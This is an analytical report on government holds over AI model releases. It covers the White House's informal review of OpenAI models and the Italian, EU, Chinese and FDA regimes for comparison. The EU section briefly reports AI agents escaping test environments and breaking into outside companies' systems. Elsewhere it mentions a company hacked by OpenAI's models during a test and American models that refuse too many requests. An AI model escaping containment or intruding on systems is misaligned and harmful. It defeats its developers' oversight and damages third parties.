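Techopedia reported, second-hand, that Lutnick telephoned Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. Lutnick may not have needed to make a spoken threat, because two weeks earlier his order had forced a rival's product off the market within hours. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls that order "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

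A company might comply with a request to delay a release because refusing could lead to a more expensive formal order. Let C be the cost of the requested delay, L the cost of a formal order, and q the chance that refusing leads to one. Complying is cheaper when C < q × L. An order to withdraw a model worldwide with no end date costs far more than a two-week preview. If it costs ten times as much, the company should agree whenever it sees more than a 10 percent chance of an order. Officials don't need to mention a penalty, and staying vague may help them because the company then can't rule one out. The company will also want their goodwill when its next model is ready.

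OpenAI might have staged the release even without the government's request. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners in April, and OpenAI cited uncertainty about what tests can show as a reason for a phased release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But Altman called the limited preview "bad news" in a public post and said the company had been planning an open launch. The request therefore probably caused the delay, though OpenAI's own caution may have made it easier to accept.

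### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. On August 4 officials briefed invited companies on it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would receive the details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that Trump's order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The order therefore did not require the administration to keep the framework private.

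Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log their access. Several officials would take part, and no single office would be in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product, which makes the test results more relevant but leaves less time to fix a serious flaw before the planned launch.

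The framework excludes open models, although early review matters most for them because no later order can undo their release. The exclusion may be practical, since many of the leading open models are Chinese and their developers would have little reason to volunteer for an American review. But that would not explain excluding an American company that is about to publish the weights of a very capable model.

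On August 3, five senators sent the administration nine questions in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) and requested answers within 30 days. They asked what standards would justify a restriction, which officials would decide, how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They also asked about cases where officials informally request changes to a model while raising the prospect of export controls or another penalty. The senators wanted the legal authority for such requests and a written record of them.

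A month later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had gone through a government review. Altman called the review a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said officials had not asked for any changes (The Next Web, 2026). Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for hacking (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), but it went on broad release without the kind of government-requested preview that had delayed the less capable GPT-5.6. The government could still have treated the two models consistently, because Astra had stronger safeguards, and a review that ends before the planned launch date causes no visible delay. But outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly officials tested Astra, because both the standard and the results are secret.

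Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued to obtain the framework on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on public access to government records. The government soon released 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. On October 30 the national cyber director's office replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November.

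One of the records is the seven-page framework itself, dated July 31. Officials argued that unauthorized disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the framework. The only record officials identified on this point was a May draft of the executive order, which they withheld as privileged legal and policy advice. They have therefore not explained in public what would entitle them to require a company's cooperation. This doesn't show that they lack authority, since the government needs no special power to accept a company's voluntary help.

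### Whether this is licensing

Critics on both left and right say the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" (FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026)). In Conner's view, no single step amounts to licensing, but the order against Anthropic, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together do.

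The White House answers that a developer may release a model whenever it likes, which is right as a matter of formal law. Just Security argued that a real permit rule would need a statute, and that courts would quickly stop one that lacked it. But the White House's answer covers only what officials could enforce openly. If a company waits because it fears a different order under a different law, a court has no permit rule to strike down.

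A better test is what happens when the government does nothing, since that separates a license requirement from a hold. OpenAI had a model ready for open launch but kept it from the public for 13 days, until officials were satisfied, so their silence during that time had the same effect as a refusal. The messages clearing individual partners also look much more like permits than the White House's statement suggests. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6.

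There is less evidence for a standing system. Astra's review ended without demands, and a company might submit a model for reasons other than fear, such as to learn about a weakness that only the NSA knows about. The clearest evidence would be whether a developer received an order after releasing a covered model without review or against officials' wishes.

### The merits of informal review

Informal review is fast. The White House asked OpenAI for a delay within weeks of the executive order, while Congress had yet to pass any law on holding models. Informal review is also flexible, since about 20 organizations could use GPT-5.6 during the hold, whereas the export-control order led Anthropic to cut off every Fable customer. BGR's analysts call the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified benchmark is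 a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Even Conner accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model.

Critics object most to the missing criteria and reasons. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an open evaluation, unlike a hidden one, helps businesses that use a model work out whether a failure came from their own setup or from a flaw in the model that nobody could have foreseen. Without a known standard, the developer also cannot prepare for the review or show that officials have treated it differently from a competitor.

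Secrecy also leaves room for favoritism. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy points to the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies and playing businesses off against one another. Conner imagines officials approving one political party as a trusted partner shortly before an election and leaving out the other, or holding a model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested release its own. He does not claim that either has happened, but nobody outside the process could detect it if it did.

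In September, a coalition of 28 groups, from the Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, warned that rules shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Companies outside the framework avoid its delays, but they may not know how close their next model is to the threshold, and they have no say in rules that could later apply to them.

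The senators worried mainly that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order against Anthropic. They also noted that a company hacked by OpenAI's models during a test had used a Chinese model to investigate, because American ones refused too many requests. Neither example is strong evidence about the effect of holds, since share prices rise for many reasons and the refusals came from the developers' own safeguards. But the worry is reasonable, because a business that has built a product on one model loses money if that model becomes unavailable without warning.

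Most of these complaints are about secrecy, which informal review doesn't require. Officials could keep the benchmark classified and still publish who decides, how long the review lasts and how a developer can respond. The coalition accepted that some details should stay secret. A memo that the Federation of American Scientists presented in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recommends independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both would make favoritism easier to spot without slowing an urgent request.

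### What is known on the six questions

| Question | GPT-5.6 request | Framework since August |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order the hold? | Two White House offices asked for it; CAISI did the testing | The NSA director decides which models are covered; several officials take part in the review |
| On what finding? | General security concerns, with no published standard | A classified cyber threshold for coverage; no public standard for delaying a release |
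| With what notice and reasons? | Private talks before the launch | Private talks; participating companies know the rules |
| For how long? | 13 days, with no announced limit | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners receive the model; no public limit on later delay |
| On what lifting conditions? | Further tests and meetings, with no published passing mark | None made public |
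| Under whose review? | No formal appeal | No public appeal process; the executive order creates no enforceable rights |

The lack of an appeal is the hardest of these gaps to fill while the process stays voluntary. A company that agrees to a request has no formal decision to challenge, whereas Anthropic had a letter that it could have asked a court to set aside. The company would first have to persuade a judge that its agreement was not voluntary. Protect Democracy's lawsuit may eventually make the framework public, but it concerns access to records and cannot settle whether officials may pressure a company to delay a release.

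## Orders and approval rules in Italy, the European Union and China

In March 2023, Italy ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in the country. Within two weeks, Italian regulators published what OpenAI had to do to bring ChatGPT back. The US government first held up the release of an AI model more than three years after Italy's order. The European Union has been able to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. In China, a company must register a public chatbot with the authorities before launching it. All three systems are based on published law, unlike the White House's request to delay GPT-5.6.

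### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) enforces the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in Italy. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI fixed the bug, but the Garante opened an urgent investigation and issued its order on March 30.

The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, acted alone under an emergency rule. An unofficial English translation of the order, the Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), quotes the rule, which lets the president use the authority's powers when there is no time to convene its four-member board. The measure lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. The board ratified this one on April 8. The board therefore reviews an urgent hold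 even if the company never requests a review, although the reviewers are the president's own colleagues.

Stanzione found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for collecting that data to train its models. He also found that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the bug among the events that prompted the investigation, but it is not among these four findings.

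The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The company had 20 days to report what it had done and to answer the findings. As a foreign company, it had 60 days to appeal to an Italian court. Disobeying the order could lead to a fine or criminal prosecution.

Stanzione did not explain why the matter was too urgent to hold a hearing first. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and OpenAI had already trained the models on the disputed data, so a week's notice would have made little difference to most of the findings. The risk to children was a stronger reason to act quickly, because they could receive unsuitable answers on any day the service stayed open. Since OpenAI could not tell children from adults, he applied the order to everyone in Italy. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026, when it could not tell foreign users from Americans and shut out both.

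Legally, the order restricted the use of data, not the model. But OpenAI could not run ChatGPT for people in Italy without processing their data, so it blocked users there. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review*, 2023). The service continued in other countries, so this was a partial hold. Blocking by country is easier than blocking by nationality because a company can usually estimate where a user is connecting from.

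### The conditions for bringing ChatGPT back

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on April 3 and its executives met the board by video two days later. On April 11 the board issued a second order, published as the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set out nine changes. OpenAI had to make the first seven by April 30:

1. publish a notice explaining how it trains on personal data and what rights people have;
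2. give people in Italy, including those who do not use ChatGPT, an online tool for objecting to the use of their data;
3. provide a tool for correcting false information about them, or for erasing their data if correction is technically impossible;
4. show the notice to new users before they register and to existing users when they return;
5. stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that requires weighing the company's needs against people's rights;
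6. let users object to training on their data if it chose legitimate interest;
7. ask users in Italy for their age when they return, and turn away those who give an age under 18.

The other two changes had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15, with content agreed with the Garante. It also had to submit a plan for real age verification by May 31 and start the verification by September 30.

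The board agreed to suspend the hold as soon as OpenAI had completed the first seven changes. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, which was 29 days after the original order and two days before the deadline. By then, it had added an information page for users and non-users, according to *At the speed of AI* (2023) by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

Most of the conditions matched a finding in the first order, and OpenAI could meet them in weeks because they mainly concerned notices, forms and account settings. Even with these changes, a child could get past the age question by lying, and ChatGPT could still give false information about people. The board accepted interim protection so the service could return during the investigation, and it reserved the right to impose another urgent measure if OpenAI's changes were inadequate.

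The Garante's first order set no conditions for lifting the hold. For 12 days OpenAI knew what the Garante objected to but not what would satisfy it, and the Garante's board wrote the conditions after hearing the company's offers. Some negotiation was probably useful, since officials might otherwise have demanded something technically impossible. But unlike the commitments that ended the hold on Fable 5, the Garante's conditions were numbered legal obligations with dates, and the public could read them while the hold was still in force.

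### The fine and the court in Rome

The investigation lasted another year and a half. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month media campaign, announcing the decision that December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the fine the first for generative AI under the GDPR. Among other violations, the Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, trained its models without a proper legal basis, and failed to carry out the information campaign from the April order.

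OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the Rome court suspended the fine on condition that the company post a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole decision. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court's reasoning concerned only jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European establishment when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could act on behalf of its own residents. In February 2024 Ireland's data-protection authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment. The court held that any unfinished case should then have moved to the Irish authority.

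The Garante had argued that the rule did not apply to violations completed before the Irish company took on that role. Judge Damiana Colla replied that courts would then have to examine the merits of a case to find out who had the right to decide it. Other European authorities with open investigations had already sent their files to Ireland.

The court annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the privacy law, and the annulment did not concern the 2023 hold. The hold led to visible changes in the service within a month, while the fine took 19 months and was later annulled. The hold therefore looks like a much stronger tool, but no court ever tested the findings that led OpenAI to make those changes. OpenAI could have appealed the hold, but ChatGPT was back online before the 60-day appeal period ended.

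The ruling also limits what the Garante could do today about a developer whose main European establishment is in Ireland. Article 66 of the GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory, but for no more than three months. A longer restriction would normally have to come from the Irish data protection authority or through the EU's joint procedures.

### The order against DeepSeek

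The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a low-cost chatbot that became popular worldwide in January 2025. On January 28 it sent questions to the two companies behind the service. They replied the next day that they did not operate in Italy, had removed their app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to EU privacy law. On January 30 the Garante's board ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

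According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), Italians could still use the chatbot through its website, so the GDPR applied regardless of the companies' plans. The Garante found that DeepSeek had not answered its main questions, had an inadequate privacy policy available only in English, stored data in China without the required safeguards, and had failed to appoint a representative in the EU.

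The board called the restriction "definitive", but also urgent and subject to the outcome of an unfinished investigation. It set no end date and listed no steps for lifting the order. The companies could infer some obvious fixes from the findings, such as a proper privacy notice and an EU representative, but could not know whether these would be enough. The board had published a list of such steps for OpenAI after that company offered to cooperate, whereas DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it.

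The order appears to still be in force. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, gives no revocation date. In July 2026, Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy* described the restriction among the measures in the Garante's report on its 2025 work and mentioned no later change.

DeepSeek nevertheless remained available. The journalist Alessandro Longo reported that people who had already downloaded the app could keep using it, and that the website still worked. In *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, he explained that Italian law lets officials make internet providers block pirated football and illegal betting, but gave the Garante no such power over privacy violations. The Garante wrote to an association of providers, which replied that it was open to dialogue but would not block anything without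 a legal obligation.

Italy's competition authority then negotiated improvements to the same service, after opening a case over DeepSeek's weak warnings that its chatbot can invent facts. In its decision of December 16, 2025, the AGCM (2025) recorded DeepSeek's promises to add permanent warnings in Italian and to show Italian terms of use to visitors with Italian internet addresses. The decision came eleven months after another Italian authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

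This case differs from the ChatGPT case mostly because Italy had less leverage over DeepSeek. OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe and blocked its own users. The AGCM found that DeepSeek had no offices outside China and offered its chatbot for free, so it had few European assets or sales to lose. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, and the order does not affect copies that people run on their own computers.

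### What the EU's AI Act allows

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, but no developer needs the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models that could affect the EU market or public safety on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

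The Commission's powers run from asking questions to taking a model off the market.

- Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information, and must explain the purpose and set a deadline.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
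- Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls these measures "requests", but an Article 93 request is in practice an order, because a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines became available on August 2, 2026, a year after the obligations began to apply.

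The Act is less clear about what the Commission must find before it removes a model. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The next item in Article 93, on restriction, withdrawal and recall, has no such condition and is subject only to the article's general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act sets a lower bar for removing a model than for requiring better safeguards. EU courts would probably resist that result, because EU law requires officials to choose the least burdensome measure that achieves their aim. The Commission would then have to show why a repair or a partial restriction was not enough.

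Article 94 gives a developer the right to know the exact grounds for a measure and to respond before it takes effect. This protection comes from the EU's rules on product inspections, which give a company at least ten working days to respond. Officials can act before hearing the company if the matter is too urgent, but they must then hear it as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic neither of these protections in June.

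The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. These commitments would serve much the same purpose as Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department, but through a formal decision with a legal basis. The Act does not set a maximum length for a restriction or describe how one ends if the two sides fail to agree.

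A developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, and can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. If the decision imposes a fine, the judges can set a different amount. The threat of a fine strongly suggests that an Article 93 "request" can be challenged too, because EU courts look at whether an act has binding legal effects, though the Commission might argue that a request is not a decision. Delay is a larger problem, because a case can easily last more than a year and the measure stays in force unless the court suspends it. To get a suspension, a developer would have to show both a plausible case and serious, irreparable harm, and courts often treat financial loss as reparable.

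### The planned investigations and the research exemption

Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. The companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and broke into outside systems. In October, The Next Web relayed a Euronews report that the Commission was asking both companies how they test and contain their models. Opening an investigation does not itself put a model on hold, and nothing in these reports suggests that the Commission intends to withdraw one.

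Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these tests, The Next Web reported, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Exempting the tests would serve a sensible purpose, since developers need to try dangerous tasks in a closed environment to find out what a model can do, and legal risk might lead them to test less.

The same article adds a limit: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside a laboratory or simulation. A test that was supposed to stay inside a simulation doesn't fit that definition well, even if the model reaches the real world by breaking into a real company's computers. The EU courts would have to decide whether the developer's intention or the actual result counts.

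The exemption is weaker for models that a company already sells, because it covers only activity before a model's release. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treated a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run and expected developers of systemic-risk models to manage risks throughout it. Guidelines do not bind the courts, but once a model is on the market, the Commission can at least ask for records of earlier tests to judge whether the developer assessed its risks properly.

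The dispute affects both these investigations and the Commission's power to impose a hold. If the lawyers' broad reading is right, officials may have to wait until a developer releases a model before they can act on what happened in testing. That would be a serious gap if the developer plans to publish the model's weights.

### China's registration rule

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Under Article 17, every company that offers a public service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms before launch. In practice, these services include general chatbots.

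The Chinese term for this step means "filing", which suggests that a company merely notifies officials. In practice it works as a license requirement, because officials test the service and the company waits for them to accept the filing. A provider applies to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the application and tries out the model before passing the case to the national office in Beijing. The application includes:

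- a report on the company's own safety assessment;
- the terms of service;
- the rules that staff follow when labeling training data;
- the list of blocked keywords;
- the questions the company used to test the model.

A technical standard of February 2024, TC260-003, which China later turned into a national standard, specifies what the company must test. It lists 31 risks, from content that undermines state power to discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. The company must have at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless questions. The limit on refusing harmless questions discourages developers from passing the test by blocking every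 sensitive subject.

A developer in China therefore has a numerical passing mark to meet, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had in June 2026. The scores are less objective than they look, because someone has to judge whether an answer on a political subject is acceptable. They also measure mainly the content of a chatbot's answers, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computer systems.

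The *Interim Measures* set no deadline for officials to decide. The older rules on recommendation algorithms give the CAC 30 working days to process a complete algorithm filing, but that deadline does not cover the full review of a generative model. Practitioners commonly estimate that the full review takes several months, depending on how many corrections officials ask for. Apps that simply build on a registered model can use a lighter provincial procedure. The CAC counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Its lists omit refused and withdrawn requests, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

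The *Interim Measures* give a refused applicant no special appeal. Chinese administrative law generally lets a company ask for reconsideration within 60 days or sue within six months, but that requires a decision to challenge, and officials can instead keep returning an application for changes. Because the process is called a filing, it is also doubtful whether the company can rely on China's general licensing law, which requires written reasons for a refusal. Most applicants have good reason to revise and resubmit, since they will need the same officials' approval for later products.

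The rule does not cover models that companies or research institutes develop and use without offering them to the public in China. A developer can therefore use an unregistered model internally, including for AI research. The *Interim Measures* regulate services and do not clearly cover a developer that publishes a model's weights without running a chatbot.

### The six questions compared

| Question | Italy | European Union | China |
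|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order the hold? | The Garante's board, or its president alone in an emergency | The European Commission | No order is necessary; the CAC must accept the registration before launch |
| On what finding? | Breaches of privacy law, which an urgent order can find provisionally | A measure must be "necessary and appropriate"; the exact standard for withdrawal is unsettled | The provider has not shown that its service meets the security requirements |
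| With what notice and reasons? | Written reasons; OpenAI had no hearing first, and DeepSeek had two days of correspondence | Exact grounds and at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases | Published test standards; officials request corrections during the review |
| For how long? | 29 days for ChatGPT; no end date for DeepSeek | No maximum | Until registration, with no fixed deadline for the full review |
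| On what lifting conditions? | Seven published changes for ChatGPT; none for DeepSeek | None in advance, but binding commitments can end a case | Passing the tests and correcting the application |
| Under whose review? | The ordinary courts | The General Court, then the Court of Justice | General administrative remedies, which are hard to use without a formal refusal |

If officials do nothing, a model stays available in Italy and the rest of the EU but unavailable in China. The formal rule made little difference with DeepSeek, because Italians kept using the chatbot despite Italy's order to stop the service.

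## Clinical holds on drug trials

A clinical hold is an FDA order not to begin or continue a drug trial. It is the agency's closest equivalent to a deployment hold, closer than the approval of finished drugs, which talk of an "FDA for AI" brings to mind. The FDA issues hundreds of these orders a year under published rules. It gives the company no hearing beforehand, but it provides written reasons and replies within 30 days after the company answers its concerns. Drugs already on sale are harder to stop. In July 2025, for example, Sarepta Therapeutics at first refused an FDA request to stop shipping a gene therapy linked to two deaths.

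### How a trial begins

Federal law bars companies from distributing a new drug across state lines until the FDA approves it. Approval requires human trials, so the law exempts drugs under study. To get the exemption, the trial's sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, files an investigational new drug application. The application describes the planned trial, how the sponsor makes the drug, and the results of laboratory and animal tests.

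According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees, unless it imposes a hold. The 30-day wait works like a short license requirement, because nobody may give the drug to a participant during that time without the agency's agreement. After that, the FDA's silence counts as permission. But if the FDA imposes a hold, the trial stays stopped until the agency tells the sponsor it may proceed, even if officials miss their deadline for replying.

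The FDA wrote this procedure into its regulations in 1987. Several commenters supported the move, but others objected to the proposed criteria and procedures, according to the FDA's preamble to the rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. Congress added the hold power to the statute in 1997.

### The grounds for a hold

Drug trials normally run in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a small number of people, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it in a larger group. The FDA can hold a trial in any phase if it finds that:

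- participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
- the researchers lack the training or experience to run the trial;
- the brochure that tells researchers about the drug is misleading, wrong or seriously incomplete;
- the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks;
- a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children, because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

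The FDA can also put a Phase 2 or 3 trial on hold if its design is clearly too poor to meet the trial's stated objectives. Participants in such a trial would take a risk without anyone learning whether the drug works.

The FDA has the most discretion when it imposes a hold for missing information. Officials need to show only that the sponsor has not supplied enough data for them to judge whether the drug is dangerous. Uncertainty therefore counts against the sponsor, although the sponsor can usually resolve it by running another test.

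The FDA has additional grounds for halting trials that lack a proper comparison group. For example, it can stop such a trial if it is drawing patients away from a better-designed study, or if another available drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk. In these two situations, the agency ordinarily intends to stop only new enrollment, so that patients already receiving the drug can continue.

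### Full and partial holds

A full hold on a running trial stops recruitment and normally takes current participants off the drug. The FDA can let them continue if stopping would be less safe for them. A partial hold restricts only some of the work, such as higher doses, longer treatment or a particular group of patients.

CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* describes a typical partial hold. Four patients in a MacroGenics trial had serious safety events, and one of them died. The company paused enrollment and told the FDA, which then barred new patients but let existing ones stay on the drug. Patients who were responding to the drug could lose that benefit if they stopped, while new patients could try something else.

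Partial holds can also be limited to the group of patients in which a problem appeared. The FDA imposed one on bluebird bio's gene therapy for sickle cell disease that covered only patients under 18, after a participant in that age group developed persistent anemia. The cause was an underlying genetic condition, according to Clinical Leader (2024), and the FDA lifted the hold once the company had procedures to screen later participants for it.

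The agency sometimes also halts trials of products other than the one that raised the concern. In January 2026 it put trials of two Regenxbio gene therapies on hold after doctors found a brain tumor in one participant, who had received only one of the two (BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'*). The agency paused the other therapy's trials because the two products were similar. This is reasonable when a shared component may be the cause, but it can also stop a safe treatment because of a problem in another.

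### Notice, reply and appeal

The procedure runs in five steps.

1. The FDA tries to discuss and resolve the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face "immediate and serious risk". The FDA's biologics center, which handles vaccines, gene therapies and similar products, also allows its staff to impose a hold without discussion if they cannot reach the sponsor.
2. The director of the review division responsible for the drug, or someone acting for the director, issues the order. A telephone call is enough, but the official must identify the studies and briefly explain the reason.
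3. The division director sends a written explanation within 30 days.
4. The sponsor submits a "complete response" that deals with every issue in the order. The FDA then has 30 days to lift or keep the hold, in writing and with reasons.
5. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive. After five inactive years, it may terminate it.

The order thus comes from a technical official fairly low in the agency, who knows the file and does not need a political superior's consent. The 30-day deadline for a reply applies only once the sponsor's response is complete, so officials can restart the clock by finding that something is missing. A hold has no maximum length. The deadlines limit only how long the FDA may take to reply, so a sponsor that cannot satisfy the agency may wait for years.

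A sponsor that disagrees with a hold first raises it with the division, and can then ask for a meeting with managers. It can suggest that the FDA consult outside experts, but the agency decides whether to invite them. An ombudsman handles procedural complaints, such as late replies. All of these people work for the FDA or advise it at its invitation.

Terminating an application requires more steps. The FDA must propose the termination, give the sponsor 30 days to respond, and offer a hearing if it rejects the response. It can skip these steps only if continuing the trial presents an "immediate and substantial danger" to health. In that case, the head of the drug or biologics center must sign the order, and the hearing comes afterwards.

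The regulations also cover informal pressure. Anything the FDA tells a sponsor about a trial's deficiencies is "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with it. A sponsor may still follow the advice to avoid a hold, but it knows whether it has received an order, whereas OpenAI could not say with confidence in June 2026 whether it had.

### How often the FDA imposes holds

In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug center received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the first 30 days. Problems with the drug's chemistry or manufacturing were the most common reason, followed by clinical issues such as dosing, then animal toxicology. Hold rates were similar for rare and common diseases, and for companies and academic researchers. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

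Those figures cover one year and only the first decision on each application. They leave out holds on trials already under way, which are more likely to follow an injury. They also exclude sponsors who changed their plans during the 30 days to avoid a hold. So 8.9 percent is a poor measure of how often the FDA's concerns alter a trial.

Later counts suggest that holds became more common for a time. *The Wall Street Journal* obtained FDA records under the Freedom of Information Act and counted 747 holds in 2022, against an average of 664 a year from 2017 to 2021. According to the summary in *Is FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer* (2024), holds rose by 66 percent between 2014 and 2021 while applications rose by 43 percent. Holds per application therefore rose by about 16 percent. The same article cites an FDA analysis of 956 cancer drugs submitted from 2014 to 2017. The agency had put 75 of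 them on hold, two thirds of those before Phase 1 began.

The drug center imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, its highest total in 12 years, while the biologics center's holds on cell and gene therapies fell to 70 in calendar year 2022, less than half the 2018 number (Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*). Across the biologics center, the share of applications on hold fell from 26 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 8.4 percent by the third quarter of fiscal year 2024. Christopher Joneckis, a center official, attributed the decline to earlier meetings with sponsors, revised internal procedures and staff training (RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER*, 2024).

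A pilot program in 2023 and 2024 may have contributed to the falling rate of holds. *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs*, by Tull, Boehmer and colleagues, found that the program reduced holds on gene therapies, according to Inside Health Policy. Tull, Boehmer and colleagues are current and former FDA officials assessing their own agency's work, but the explanation is plausible, because a telephone call is better than a hold when a reviewer's question can be answered in a week. The rate could also have fallen because reviewers became more lenient, and the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

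It is harder to establish how long holds last. Companies publicly announced 33 holds on cell and gene therapies between January 2020 and December 2022. The FDA had lifted about 80 percent of them by the time researchers stopped counting, after an average of 6.2 months. That average excludes holds still in force, so the true average is longer. Companies may also be more likely to announce a hold on an important product than on a minor one. The most common trigger was a patient's death or another adverse event, and the FDA most often asked for changes to the trial plan.

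None of these numbers measures how much harm the holds prevented. When a hold works, nobody takes the drug in the way that worried the FDA, so nobody learns what would have happened. If a company corrects its dosing plan and the resumed trial goes well, the correction may have prevented injuries, or the original plan may have been safe too.

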